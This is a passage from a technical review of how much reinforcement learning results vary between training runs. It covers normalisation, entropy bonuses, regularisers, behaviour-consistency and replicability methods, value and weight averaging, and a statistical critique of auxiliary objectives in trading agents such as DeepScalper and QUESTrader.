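The same project scored every objective tried during the search, grouped by what the agent had to predict. Predicting the next state from the current state and action usually helped. On all three tasks with numerical input, predicting the reward lowered average scores by 11 to 114 points, and predicting which action the agent had taken lowered them by 32 to 109. The search trained only one seed per objective, so these comparisons don't measure the spread across seeds. They do show that a popular auxiliary objective can lower average scores, particularly for agents that take numerical input instead of images, as most trading agents do.

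### Normalisation in PPO and SAC

Bjorck and colleagues tested one agent and warned that other algorithms might need other remedies. Tanaka and Mahmood tested two of the remedies from that study on PPO and SAC, with 100 runs of each version on 59 tasks. They applied layer normalisation to every hidden layer of the actor and critic, penultimate normalisation to both networks, or both methods, and left all other settings unchanged.

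For each task, they divided the modified agent's IPR-90 (the range between the 5th and 95th percentile runs) by the original agent's, so a value below 1 means the spread narrowed. They also divided the original agent's median score by the modified agent's, so a value below 1 means the median improved.

In PPO, normalisation generally either narrowed the spread with little loss in score or raised the scores, and combining both types worked best. In SAC, the spread mostly stayed the same or widened. These results are based on 100 runs per task, which makes them much stronger evidence than most of the 2021 results, which are based on ten. SAC might still benefit from normalisation with other settings, because a normalised network may need a different learning rate.

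Saturation may help explain the result for SAC. SAC calculates its bonus for randomness after the tanh step. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, derive what this does to an actor that draws its raw output u from a normal distribution. If c is the weight of the bonus, it pulls the mean of u towards zero with a strength of

2c × |average of tanh(u)|

When u is far from zero, the output tanh(u) saturates near −1 or 1. The critic's influence on the actor then fades, but the pull is close to its maximum of 2c. SAC may therefore already have some of the protection that DrQ-v2 lacked, which would leave less for normalisation to fix. Nobody has tested this explanation for the difference in spread.

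*Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026) casts further doubt on saturation as a general cause of failure in SAC. It tries to restore the part of the gradient that tanh removes, on tasks that call for extreme actions. In one task, an object must reach a target as fast as possible by accelerating fully and then braking fully. Plain SAC already chose nearly extreme actions, and restoring the gradient made it perform worse. The change did not improve a simulated driving agent either, though the driving results come mostly from one pair of runs. The experiments did not examine runs that get stuck early, so they don't contradict the findings on DrQ-v2.

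Saturated actions can also be part of a good policy. A PPO policy that He and colleagues trained to walk with a simulated 80-muscle leg earned high returns even though 89% of its muscle commands were within 5% of a limit.

The explanation for DrQ-v2 doesn't apply to PPO, because PPO's updates depend on the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. He and colleagues show that the tanh step cancels out of this ratio, so it doesn't weaken the gradient in the same way. Normalisation presumably narrowed PPO's spread for another reason, which may be that Tanaka and Mahmood's PPO networks used tanh in their hidden layers, where it can also saturate, while their SAC networks used ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged. Layer normalisation would keep the inputs to those tanh units in a useful range. Training both algorithms with each function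 would test this.

### Entropy bonuses, weight decay and dropout

Researchers often add an entropy bonus like SAC's to PPO to help runs escape poor policies. *Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) compares PPO without a bonus to three versions that reward randomness in different ways. On HalfCheetah, the average scores differed considerably, but the best seeds of every version did about equally well. The versions with lower averages mostly had more seeds that settled on a mediocre gait. This suggests that the form of the bonus can change how often runs get stuck, but the versions also used different bonus weights, which may explain part of the difference.

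How the bonus is calculated also affects saturation. Across three seeds of the muscle task with a tanh step, He and colleagues found that 71% of commands were near a limit when they measured randomness before the tanh step, 30% when they removed the bonus, and 19% when they measured randomness after the step. The common practice in PPO of measuring it before the step can therefore push actions towards their limits. In a task where a simulated dog has to stand, a penalty on large raw outputs gave almost the same average outputs as the bonus measured after tanh, but the two agents' returns differed by 129 points. The study did not measure whether any of these choices narrows the spread between seeds.

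The broadest comparison of standard regularisers is *Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019), which added six of them to PPO, SAC, TRPO and A2C on nine robot tasks, with five seeds each. They included L2 regularisation, often called weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights, and L1, which penalises the sum of their absolute values. Weight clipping caps each weight. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and batch normalisation rescales features using the average and spread of the current batch.

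A regulariser counted as helpful if it reached a minimum score and its mean score minus one SD exceeded the original agent's mean. It counted as harmful if its mean plus one SD fell below the original agent's mean.

| Regulariser | Helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| L2 (weight decay) | 53% | 0% |
| Entropy bonus | 44% | 0% |
| L1 | 44% | 3% |
| Dropout | 33% | 44% |
| Weight clipping | 31% | 6% |
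| Batch normalisation | 14% | 67% |

The percentages cover all combinations of algorithm and task, except TRPO with dropout, because dropout doesn't work with TRPO. Nearly all the harm from dropout and batch normalisation was to PPO, TRPO and A2C, which learn from fresh experience. Both methods often helped SAC. Weight decay helped PPO on six of the nine tasks, and the entropy bonus helped it on two.

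A regulariser that makes runs more consistent passes this test more easily, because the test subtracts the SD of the regularised runs. But the test doesn't compare that SD with the original agent's, so it can't show whether the spread narrowed. In a few cases, such as PPO on a simulated humanoid, some regularisers produced a reasonable policy when the original settings did not. This could reduce failures, but five seeds are too few to estimate a failure rate.

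Adjusting PPO's ordinary settings has not clearly reduced the spread either. *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) describes an agent that chooses drug doses in simulated clinical trials. After finding large differences between seeds, the paper tests whether changing the batch size or the weight of the entropy bonus reduces them. Both settings affected the balance between stable training, patient safety and choosing the right dose, but with three seeds per setting, no combination was clearly best.

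## Can training aim directly at consistency between runs?

Training can aim directly at consistency between runs, with partial success. A method from May 2026 makes separate runs learn far more similar policies, and it also narrowed the spread in their scores with one of the two algorithms tested. Other methods steady a single run or average its value estimates to make them more reliable. This sometimes narrows the spread between runs too, but doesn't guarantee it.

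### What it means for two runs to behave alike

Two runs can earn the same episodic return through different behavior. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) shows three ordinary runs of an agent that learned to move a simulated cheetah. One set off with a small hop, another walked, and the third made a medium hop before a larger jump. The paper therefore compares policies' behavior as well as their returns.

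1. Train the same configuration several times with different seeds.
2. Let all the trained policies act, and pool the states they visit.
3. In each state, measure how much each pair of policies differs in the probabilities it gives to actions.
4. Average over all states and pairs.

Step 3 uses the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit. As with the spread of scores, runs that all fail in the same way would get a perfect score, so the measure needs to be reported with the average return.

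### Holding runs together with randomness

A run normally has no access to the other runs, so training cannot directly penalise it for differing from them. Hussing and colleagues instead pull every run towards the same fixed reference, a policy that picks all actions with equal probability. SAC's entropy bonus already does this, and its weight is called the temperature, α. In the idealised case with a finite list of actions, the policy picks action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a) ÷ α), where Q(a) is the critic's estimate.

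Let Δ be the largest difference between two runs' estimates for any action in a state. If both runs use the same temperature, Δ provably limits how far apart their policies can be in that state.

1. The logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for an action is (Q₁(a) − Q₂(a)) ÷ α + log(Z₂ ÷ Z₁). Z₁ and Z₂ are the sums that make each policy's probabilities add up to 1.
2. The first term is at most Δ ÷ α. Every part of Z₂ is at most exp(Δ ÷ α) times the matching part of Z₁, so the second term is also at most Δ ÷ α.
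3. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm, so it is at most 2Δ ÷ α.

Suppose one run assigns a value of 10 to "left" and 8 to "right", and another run assigns the reverse. At a temperature of 0.2, each agent picks its higher-valued action more than 99.99% of the time, and the divergence is 10. At a temperature of 4, the divergence drops to 0.12, but each agent picks its lower-valued action 38% of the time.

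A practical method therefore needs a high temperature only where runs disagree. The algorithm, QED, estimates where they disagree from a single run by comparing the two critics that SAC already trains. At each actor update, QED does the following:

1. In each state, sample eight actions from the current policy.
2. For each action, take the absolute difference between the two critics' estimates.
3. Summarise the eight differences with a statistic that gives most weight to the large ones (the 0.9 expectile).
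4. Divide by k times the number of action dimensions. A smaller k gives a higher temperature and more similar runs.
5. Keep the result between SAC's usual temperature and a cap of 0.2, and use it as the temperature in that state.

As the critics come to agree, the temperature falls back to its usual value.

Hussing and colleagues tested whether two critics in one run can substitute for critics from different runs. Across 18 tasks, early disagreement between the two critics explained 77% of the variation in how much estimates differed between runs. This is weaker support than it sounds, because tasks with larger estimates would tend to have larger disagreements of both kinds. The two critics also learn from the same experience, so comparing them can't show what another run might have discovered.

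### Similar behaviour, but not always similar scores

The main experiment used 18 simulated control tasks, with ten seeds per version and two million steps per run. It added QED to SAC with layer normalisation and to MAD-SAC, a version of SAC that also trains its critics on experience generated by a learned model of the environment.

| Effect of QED | SAC | MAD-SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence between policies | about 100 times lower | about 100 times lower |
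| Spread of scores | no reduction | up to 50% lower |
| Average score at the strictest setting | over 10% lower | about 5% lower |

With a well-chosen k, the policies became much more alike without a loss in average score. Agents learned more slowly because they kept exploring until their critics gave similar estimates. The method needed little extra computation.

Greater randomness lowers the KL divergence between policies even if their average actions don't change. For two normal distributions with equal standard deviations, doubling both standard deviations cuts the divergence to a quarter. So Hussing and colleagues also measured the distance between the actions that different MAD-SAC policies took over 100 steps. That distance dropped considerably, so added noise doesn't explain the whole effect.

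The 50% reduction in spread is a reduction in the width of a 95% bootstrap interval for the interquartile mean. Every version had ten seeds, so a narrower interval does suggest a smaller spread. But the interquartile mean can leave out failed runs, so this result calls for more caution.

Similar policies also didn't produce similar scores in SAC, where some runs became unstable and failed. A high temperature makes the agent consider actions it has rarely tried, for which the critic's estimates may be badly wrong. In a one-state example, actions ranged from −5 to 5 and the best rewards were at −2 and 2, but the training data covered only actions between −3 and 0. The agent found the peak at −2 with a temperature of 0.1, but with 0.15 it drifted towards actions for which the critic wrongly predicted high rewards.

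A constant high temperature caused similar trouble in MAD-SAC. It made the policies more alike on average, but more runs ended with low returns, so the spread of scores widened. At the lowest divergence tested, the mean score was about 7% below QED's.

The most striking success was on a task in which a one-legged robot must hop, chosen because its results usually vary a great deal. With k = 0.2, all the runs reached the same performance. Results were less favourable on tasks with many action dimensions, where the divergence often stayed above 1. Hussing and colleagues consider this too high for similar behaviour over many steps.

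### Identical policies through rounding

A stricter goal is to make runs produce exactly the same policy. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) defines an algorithm as replicable if two runs that share their internal random numbers but collect different data usually end with identical policies. The paper's main tool for this is rounding.

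1. Use the shared random numbers to place a grid at a random position.
2. Estimate the weights of the value function from each run's own data.
3. Move every weight to the middle of its grid cell.

If two runs' estimates of a weight differ by 0.02 and the cells are 0.2 wide, the rounded weights differ 10% of the time. With 100 such weights, at least one would almost certainly differ. For all the rounded weights to match, the estimates must be extremely close, which takes a lot of data. For an agent that explores on its own, the amount of data that guarantees replicability grows with the 56th power of the number of features, so doubling the number of features multiplies the data by about 70 quadrillion.

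This is a worst-case guarantee. In practice, across 100 runs on a pole-balancing task with a fixed dataset, a fraction of the data it requires was enough for runs to produce identical weights.

Eaton and colleagues also rounded a neural network's value estimates on two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout, with 15 runs per version. Different runs then chose the same action more often. On Breakout, however, rounding alone led to low scores because the runs agreed on wrong actions. Adding regularisation restored scores to about the original agent's level and kept the higher agreement. The experiment measured agreement between actions, which doesn't establish that the spread of scores narrowed.

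### Should every run behave the same?

Many tasks have several good solutions. In a grid world from *Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2023), two runs of one algorithm learned policies that usually led to different goals. If two strategies earn the same reward, forcing every run to learn the same one uses extra data without improving the score.

Hussing and colleagues acknowledge this objection and leave open when differences between runs are worth preserving. They argue that uniform behaviour helps people who retrain agents repeatedly. If a developer changes the reward and the new agent moves differently, either the change or the seed could be responsible. The same uncertainty complicates debugging, and if retrained agents behave differently, a safety test of one is little help in judging the next.

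That is a good reason for a developer to accept a slightly lower average score. It is a weaker reason for someone who trains several agents to keep the best one or to combine them, since combining trading agents works better when they make different mistakes. Someone who only needs reliable scores can ignore differences in behaviour that don't affect the scores.

### Steadier updates within one run

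Scores often fall sharply within a run. In an example from *For SALE* (2023), a TD3 agent had about a 30% chance of scoring at least 50% worse in one of its next ten tests.

Jabs and colleagues, who suspect that the critic causes PPO's erratic updates, try to prevent such drops. Their remedy has three steps.

1. Replace the critic with one that predicts the whole distribution of returns, represented by 51 quantiles.
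2. Compute the skewness of this distribution (how lopsided it is) or its kurtosis (how heavy its tails are).
3. Multiply the result by a chosen weight and subtract it from the advantage, PPO's estimate of how much better an action was than expected.

They trained policies with ten seeds on each of four walking tasks. The table gives the standard deviation of a trained policy's returns after single updates, averaged over seeds.

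| Task | PPO | New critic only | Kurtosis penalty | Skewness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 94 | 77 | 98 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 313 | 413 | 288 |
| Hopper | 234 | 234 | 58 | 142 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 1,246 | 196 | 227 |

The kurtosis penalty cut the standard deviation by about 75% on Hopper and Walker2D but raised it by 56% on HalfCheetah. Average returns stayed competitive. The new critic didn't help consistently without a penalty.

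These figures measure variation around one trained policy within a single run. Jabs and colleagues plot the final returns of the ten seeds but don't calculate the spread between them.

Steadier updates could narrow the spread between runs somewhat, because a run's final score depends partly on its last update. Suppose that, without this effect, scores on Walker2D would have a standard deviation of 1,000 points across runs. If the last update adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 799, the total standard deviation is 1,280. Cutting the noise to 196 lowers the total only to 1,019, a reduction of 20%.

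It is also unclear why the penalty works. As written, it depends on the state but not on the action. In a plain policy gradient, subtracting the same amount for every action in a state leaves the average update unchanged, so the benefit may come from PPO's clipping or a change in the noise of the updates.

### Averaging value estimates

DQN builds its training targets from its own value estimates, so errors in those estimates feed back into training. *Averaged-DQN* (Anschel, Baram and Shimkin, 2016) reduces these errors by averaging the estimates over time.

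1. Keep the last K saved copies of the value network.
2. Average their estimates for every action in the next state.
3. Add the highest average, discounted, to the reward, and train the current network towards the result.

In a simplified model with independent errors, this reduces the variance of the value estimates by at least a factor of K. Computing the targets takes K times as many network evaluations, but no extra weight updates. Anschel and colleagues trained seven runs per version on three Atari games. Each entry gives the mean score, with the SD between runs in brackets.

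| Game | DQN | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 245 (125) | 382 (20) | 382 (24) | – |
| Seaquest | 3,775 (1,576) | 5,740 (665) | 9,962 (1,947) | 10,475 (2,927) |
| Asterix | 196 (80) | 6,960 (999) | 8,008 (244) | 8,365 (619) |

On Breakout, averaging cut the SD by a factor of six, well above the factor of 2.4 that an F test with seven runs per version requires for significance. Anschel and colleagues trace much of DQN's spread to occasional sudden drops within runs, which averaging smooths out. On Seaquest, the SD first fell and then rose above DQN's as scores improved, though it stayed smaller than DQN's relative to the mean. On Asterix, DQN's SD was small because its runs consistently failed, scoring no better than random play.

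*Reducing Variance in Temporal-Difference Value Estimation via Ensemble of Deep Networks* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduces MeanQ, which averages the value estimates of five networks trained side by side. The average determines both the training targets and the agent's actions. The networks start with different weights, and each draws its own batches from a shared memory to make their estimates less correlated. Averaging five independent estimates reduces the SD by 55%, but if the estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is only 23%.

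MeanQ, DQN and Averaged-DQN were each run five times and compared on how much their value estimates for the start of a game differed between runs, relative to their scores. MeanQ's estimates varied less than DQN's, and its scores were higher. Averaged-DQN's estimates also varied less than DQN's, but its scores weren't generally better. These results cover value estimates and average scores, not the spread of scores between runs.

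*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, November 2026) provides data for comparing spreads. It applied MeanQ to BBF, a much larger relative of DQN, and trained five seeds on each of 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play per game. The ensemble of five networks had an interquartile mean of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for a single BBF network, and took about eight times as much computing time.

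The ensemble did not narrow the spread between runs. In the study's per-game results, its SD was lower than BBF's on 10 games and higher on 16. Averaged across games as log ratios, the ensemble's SD was about 26% higher (95% interval roughly 1% to 57%). Higher scores explain part of this increase. The ensemble also dropped two other components of BBF, so its averaging may not be responsible for the rest.

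Better estimates don't ensure similar scores, and a likely reason is that all five networks depend on one shared policy to explore. If that policy never finds a good strategy, none of the networks can learn about it, and averaging their estimates won't help.

### Averaging weights over time

Averaging a network's weights is much cheaper than training an ensemble. After each update, the program computes

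average weights ← (1 − τ) × average weights + τ × current weights

where τ is a small number. This requires one extra copy of the network. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) tested the technique on agents that learn by copying recorded behaviour. It strongly reduced the ups and downs in reward during training in every set-up and never lowered performance, but this again concerns steadiness within a run.

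Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, provide better evidence about differences between runs. They trained PPO agents to play against themselves in nine small two-player games, with 24 seeds per game. A penalty kept each agent's policy close to the policy given by its average weights. They measured exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent could gain, so lower is better.

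The study compares the final network with the averaged network from the same runs. Every result uses 24 seeds, so the 95% confidence intervals are proportional to the standard deviations. The averaged network had a narrower interval in six games and an equally wide one in three. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where players must walk across a grid to make each move, averaging narrowed the interval from ±0.125 to ±0.013 and lowered mean exploitability from 0.281 to 0.179. A competing method had an interval of ±0.000 in that game because all its runs had the same poor exploitability of 0.500.

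Averaging weights doesn't always help. *Echo* (2026) averages the weights of an auxiliary policy that helps compute the critic's targets. The averaging reduced variation across seeds on Hopper and slightly on Ant, but on Walker, turning it off reduced variation and raised mean return by 687 points.

Momentum averages recent gradients instead of weights. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that, for very small learning rates, combining stronger momentum with a lower learning rate can reduce the variance between runs while keeping expected performance and the amount of data about the same. The proof assumes that all runs start from the same weights, so it doesn't cover differences caused by initialisation.

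## Do auxiliary objectives make trading agents steadier?

Nobody has yet shown convincingly that an auxiliary objective makes a trading agent's results vary less between runs. The claim that it does comes mainly from DeepScalper, a 2022 agent whose published figures are consistent with less variation, no change or more variation. QUESTrader, a 2026 agent, earned more than plain PPO with the help of auxiliary objectives, but its results varied about as much between runs. Most other trading studies report only averages or a single backtest.

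### What "steadier" can mean

When a paper calls a trading agent stable or robust, it may mean that the agent's average score over runs is higher, that its account value fluctuates less over time, or that its runs end with similar scores. Only the last meaning concerns the spread between runs.

Lowering the volatility within each run can even widen the gap in Sharpe ratios between runs. Suppose two runs earn 5% and 15% a year, both with a volatility of 20%. If the risk-free rate is zero, their Sharpe ratios are 0.25 and 0.75. If a change to the agent halves the volatility and leaves the returns unchanged, the ratios become 0.5 and 1.5, so the gap doubles.

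Returns can vary less across seeds simply because the agents invest less. If two agents each invested only half their money, the gap between their returns would halve, but their Sharpe ratios would stay the same. A narrower spread of returns is therefore stronger evidence of steadiness if the Sharpe ratios also move closer together.

### How DeepScalper works

*DeepScalper* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that trades a single futures contract. Every minute, the agent can place a limit order, which is an offer to buy or sell a chosen quantity at a chosen price. It closes its position at the end of each day to avoid overnight risk.

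One part of the network takes in the order book (the list of other traders' outstanding offers) and the agent's position, cash and remaining time. Another part takes in prices, trading volume and 11 technical indicators. Together they produce an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the market. An algorithm related to DQN then uses the embedding to estimate the value of each possible price and each possible quantity separately. With ten prices and ten quantities, for example, it can score 20 options instead of 100 combinations.

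The reward is the change in the account's value after fees. During training, the agent also receives a "hindsight bonus":

w × (price h minutes later − current price) × position

The bonus makes the agent's choices depend on the longer trend as well as the next minute's price. Sun and colleagues leave the bonus out when they test the agent.

The auxiliary objective is to predict volatility, which the paper defines as the variance of returns. A small extra layer makes the prediction from the embedding, and its loss is the squared error:

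L(vol) = (predicted volatility − actual volatility)²

Training minimises the total loss

L = L(q) + η × L(vol)

where L(q) is the usual error in the value estimates and η sets the weight of the auxiliary objective. As in UNREAL, the extra prediction affects the agent's choices only through the shared layers.

Sun and colleagues give three reasons for predicting volatility. It fits the trader's goal of making a profit at a tolerable risk. Volatility is also easier to predict than price. Before an election result, for example, people expect a large market move without knowing its direction. And since price and volatility are related, learning about both should produce a more robust embedding. They also had an intuition that attention to market risk would make results vary less between seeds.

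Predicting volatility as an auxiliary objective could plausibly reduce variation between runs. The agent's trades are assumed not to affect market prices, so every run learns from the same volatility targets, although each run's rewards depend on its own trades. These shared targets might lead different runs to similar embeddings, but the layers that turn the embedding into order values still learn only from rewards.

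The effect also depends on units. If one-minute returns have a standard deviation of 0.05%, their variance is 0.00000025, and the squared error in predicting it would be negligible next to most other losses. Sun and colleagues do not describe rescaling the target, so setting η to 1 does not necessarily give the two objectives equal influence.

### DeepScalper's published results

Sun and colleagues tested DeepScalper on six Chinese futures, with five seeds each. Training on the two stock-index futures ran from May to December 2019, and testing ran from January to April 2020. Training on the four treasury-bond futures ran from November 2017 to April 2020, and testing lasted about 11 weeks. All the agents traded with five times their capital.

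DeepScalper had a smaller spread of total returns than the same agent without volatility prediction on all six futures, and a smaller spread of Sharpe ratios on four.

| Market and score | Mean without task | Mean with task | SD without task | SD with task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock index, total return | 9.74% | 12.74% | 5.12 | 4.65 |
| Stock index, Sharpe ratio | 1.32 | 1.76 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
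| Treasury bonds, total return | 4.17% | 4.79% | 1.44 | 0.99 |
| Treasury bonds, Sharpe ratio | 4.27 | 4.75 | 0.99 | 1.25 |

The SD was lower with the auxiliary objective in three of the four rows and higher in the other. The largest difference was in treasury returns, where the variance was 2.1 times as high without the objective as with it. With five runs per version, that ratio would have to reach 9.6 to be significant at the 5% level in an F test. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the objective's effect on the SD of treasury returns runs from a reduction of nearly 80% to more than a doubling.

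The paper does not explain how it combined the futures in each market. If each SD pools separate estimates for the individual futures, it draws on more information than an SD from five scores. In the most favourable case, with four independent futures, the required ratio would drop to about 2.8, which is still more than 2.1.

Another comparison in the same paper suggests that the differences have little to do with volatility prediction. Sun and colleagues also tested an agent that kept the auxiliary objective but lost the hindsight bonus. Its SDs were 5.07 and 0.77 on the stock indices and 1.28 and 1.21 on treasury bonds. Three of the four were close to those of the agent with only the bonus. Either removing any component widens the spread a little, or the differences are mostly chance.

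Five runs would have been enough to detect a large difference in spread. LightGBM, a supervised method that forecasts returns with decision trees, had SDs of 1.14 percentage points on the stock indices and 0.17 on treasury bonds. DeepScalper's variances were about 17 and 34 times as large, ratios well above the F test's threshold. LightGBM also earned less on average, at 7.62% on the indices and 1.45% on the bonds.

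### Six futures are not six independent tests

The spread of total return fell on all six futures, which looks more impressive. If the auxiliary objective had no effect and the six results were independent, each would have an even chance of being lower, and all six would be lower one time in 64 (p = 0.016, one-sided sign test). For the Sharpe ratio, four or more reductions out of six would happen by chance 34% of the time.

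But the futures are not independent. Sun and colleagues note that two of the treasury contracts have similar price curves, and use this to test whether an agent trained on one can trade the other. If they also used the same five seeds for every future, a seed that produced an unusually good agent on one contract could easily do the same on another. In the extreme case, the results amount to two tests, one on shares and one on bonds, and chance alone would produce a reduction in both a quarter of the time.

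Even the higher averages are uncertain. If the published SDs are those of five independent scores, a t-test gives p ≈ 0.36 for the gain in stock-index return and p ≈ 0.45 for treasuries. Sun and colleagues report p < 0.01 for both, from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. That test can't give a p-value below 0.03 with five pairs of scores, so they must have used more data points, such as daily results or a separate score for each future.

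A separate comparison of DeepScalper's components gives only averages. Adding volatility prediction raised total return from 3.62% to 4.05% without the hindsight bonus, and from 5.36% to 6.97% with it. Adding the bonus raised returns more than adding volatility prediction did, whether or not the other component was already present.

A better test would be practical. Training and testing DeepScalper takes about 1.5 hours on each stock-index future and 3.5 hours on each treasury future. If those times are for single runs, running each version 20 times on each of the six futures would take 680 hours, or about four weeks on one graphics card. With that many runs, a halving of the SD on any one future would usually be detectable. If the futures were independent, pooling them would usually make a cut of about a quarter detectable.

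### QUESTrader learns what to predict

A task such as volatility prediction may help in some market conditions but not in others. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (Orra, Choudhary and Thakur, 2026) therefore lets a PPO-based agent, QUESTrader, discover its own prediction tasks.

Each task is a general value function, which works like an ordinary value function but can add up any signal in place of the reward. If the signal on successive days is c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, the agent predicts

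c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …

If the signal is the size of each day's price move, a prediction with discount γ = 0.9 covers roughly the next ten days and serves as a volatility forecast, while one with γ = 0 covers only the next day. QUESTrader learns both the signals and the discounts, and the discounts can change from day to day.

The method uses two networks.

1. A question network looks at a short stretch of the future, which is possible in training because the prices are historical. It produces a signal and a discount for every task.
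2. The main network makes K updates. Its loss is the PPO loss plus a weighted penalty for errors in its predictions.
3. The program adds up the PPO losses after each of these updates, leaving out the prediction errors.
4. It then traces back through the K updates to work out how a small change in the question network's weights would have changed this total, and adjusts those weights to lower it.

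The quantity calculated in the last step is called a meta-gradient. Suppose the main network has a single weight θ, which starts at 0. Its PPO loss is ½(θ − 3)², so the best value is 3. The auxiliary loss is ½(θ − q)², where the question network controls q. With a learning rate of 0.1 and equal weight on both losses, θ becomes 0.3 + 0.1q after one update and 0.54 + 0.18q after two. If q starts at 0, raising it moves θ closer to 3, so the meta-gradient raises q. Changing q shifts θ nearly twice as much after two updates as after one, so it can help to look several updates ahead.

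This procedure does not reward agreement between runs. Each run adjusts its tasks to reduce its own PPO loss, and different runs may discover different tasks. DeepScalper, by contrast, gives every run the same volatility targets. QUESTrader also adds a second network with its own random initial weights, which could plausibly make runs less alike.

### Higher returns, similar spread

Orra and colleagues tested QUESTrader on 30 stocks from each of four markets: the United States (DJI), Britain (FTSE), India (Sensex) and Taiwan (TAIEX). The agents trained on data from 2010 to 2023 and traded from January 2024 to March 2025, paying a fee of 0.1% on each trade. They ran each method five times. The table gives the mean annual return in per cent, with the SD between runs in brackets.

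| Market | PPO | DeepScalper | QUESTrader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI | 15.7 (1.44) | 18.2 (1.67) | 21.8 (1.42) |
| FTSE | 13.0 (1.18) | 14.3 (1.25) | 19.2 (1.36) |
| Sensex | 11.9 (1.08) | 13.4 (1.18) | 16.7 (1.21) |
| TAIEX | 21.5 (1.96) | 26.8 (2.25) | 30.3 (2.01) |

QUESTrader had the highest average in all four markets, but its SD was lower than PPO's only on the DJI, by just 0.02 percentage points, and was slightly higher in the other three. DeepScalper's SD was higher than PPO's in all four. Comparing DeepScalper with PPO doesn't isolate the effect of the volatility task, because DeepScalper also uses a different learning algorithm and was designed to trade minute by minute.

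QUESTrader looks steadier than PPO only when the standard deviation is divided by the mean return. Its standard deviation was 6.5% to 7.2% of its mean return, compared with 9.0% to 9.2% for PPO. Most of that improvement comes from QUESTrader's higher mean.

The Sharpe ratios show the same pattern.

| Market | PPO | DeepScalper | QUESTrader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI | 1.08 (0.09) | 1.22 (0.10) | 1.46 (0.09) |
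| FTSE | 0.63 (0.06) | 0.69 (0.06) | 1.12 (0.08) |
| Sensex | 0.77 (0.06) | 0.86 (0.07) | 1.00 (0.07) |
| TAIEX | 1.00 (0.08) | 1.24 (0.10) | 1.80 (0.11) |

In absolute terms, QUESTrader's SD equals PPO's on the DJI and is higher elsewhere. With five runs, the differences are too small to establish that QUESTrader is less steady, but they don't support the claim that it is steadier.

A higher average can still help someone who deploys a single agent, because it can raise the worst returns even though the spread across runs doesn't narrow. If returns on the DJI were normally distributed with the published means and SDs, a QUESTrader run at the 5th percentile would earn about 19.4% a year, more than the 18.0% of a PPO run at the 95th.

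"Stable" in the paper's title refers mainly to training and to the behaviour of the account. QUESTrader had a lower maximum drawdown than PPO in every market (12.2% against 17.8% on the FTSE and 13.6% against 19.5% on the TAIEX), though the difference on the Sensex was very small. Orra and colleagues also compare the two agents' trades in one stock and find that QUESTrader switches less often between betting on a rise and on a fall. Both results describe how an agent trades over time, so they don't measure how much runs differ.

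### The published spreads are unusually regular

Another reason for caution about QUESTrader's SDs is that the SDs the study reports for other methods are all a similar fraction of the mean. The study compares QUESTrader with ten other reinforcement learning methods in four markets, and all 40 SDs of annual return for those methods are between 8.4% and 10.7% of the corresponding mean.

SDs from five runs should vary much more than that. Even if each method's true SD were exactly 9% of its mean, only about two thirds of the measured values would fall between 6% and 12%. Out of 40, two or three would probably be below 4%, and about one would be above 15%. Shared seeds or market conditions could make the values less independent, but would hardly make them this uniform.

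The paper doesn't explain the pattern. It also seems to contain a copying error, since it lists the same Sharpe ratio (0.940), maximum drawdown (17.423%) and Sortino ratio (1.285) for its SAC agent on both the FTSE and the TAIEX, although the returns differ. Without the scores of the individual runs, readers can't tell what the SDs measure, so even the modest improvement relative to the mean is doubtful.

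The choice of settings seems to matter far more than these SDs would suggest. On the DJI, QUESTrader's Sharpe ratio was about 0.9 with two prediction tasks and 1.4 with 16. It rose from about 0.9 to 1.0 when the meta-gradient spanned one or two updates to about 1.6 when it spanned ten. With the weakest settings, QUESTrader scored below plain PPO, which had a ratio of 1.08. The paper reports no SDs for these comparisons, so some of the differences may come from chance variation between runs.

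### Predicting price movements and sorting market patterns

Two of the ten methods are closer tests of auxiliary objectives because they add a fixed prediction task to a PPO-based trading agent. In one, from a 2022 thesis at the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki, the agent also predicts the next reward or price change. According to Orra and colleagues' description of the thesis, this task stabilised training and improved performance. But training can be stable within each run and still produce different results across runs.

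The other comes from Arabha and colleagues' 2024 study of currency trading. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, first condenses the market data. A clustering method then groups the condensed data without labels, and the agent learns to classify market patterns as an extra task. According to Orra and colleagues, this increased the overall return.

The table gives the results from the four-market comparison, again with SDs in brackets.

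| Market | PPO | With price prediction | With clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI | 15.7 (1.44) | 16.0 (1.48) | 17.9 (1.61) |
| FTSE | 13.0 (1.18) | 11.4 (1.06) | 12.2 (1.10) |
| Sensex | 11.9 (1.08) | 12.4 (1.12) | 13.6 (1.19) |
| TAIEX | 21.5 (1.96) | 24.5 (2.11) | 21.1 (1.92) |

Price prediction raised the mean return in three markets, and clustering raised it in two. In all eight comparisons, the SD moved in the same direction as the mean, as one would expect if the published SDs simply follow the means.

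Orra and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Sang and colleagues, whose agent predicts whether prices and volatility will rise or fall. In their summary of the study, Orra and colleagues say that these prediction tasks improved profitability and robustness, but they don't mention the spread between runs.

### Volatility forecasts in a supervised model

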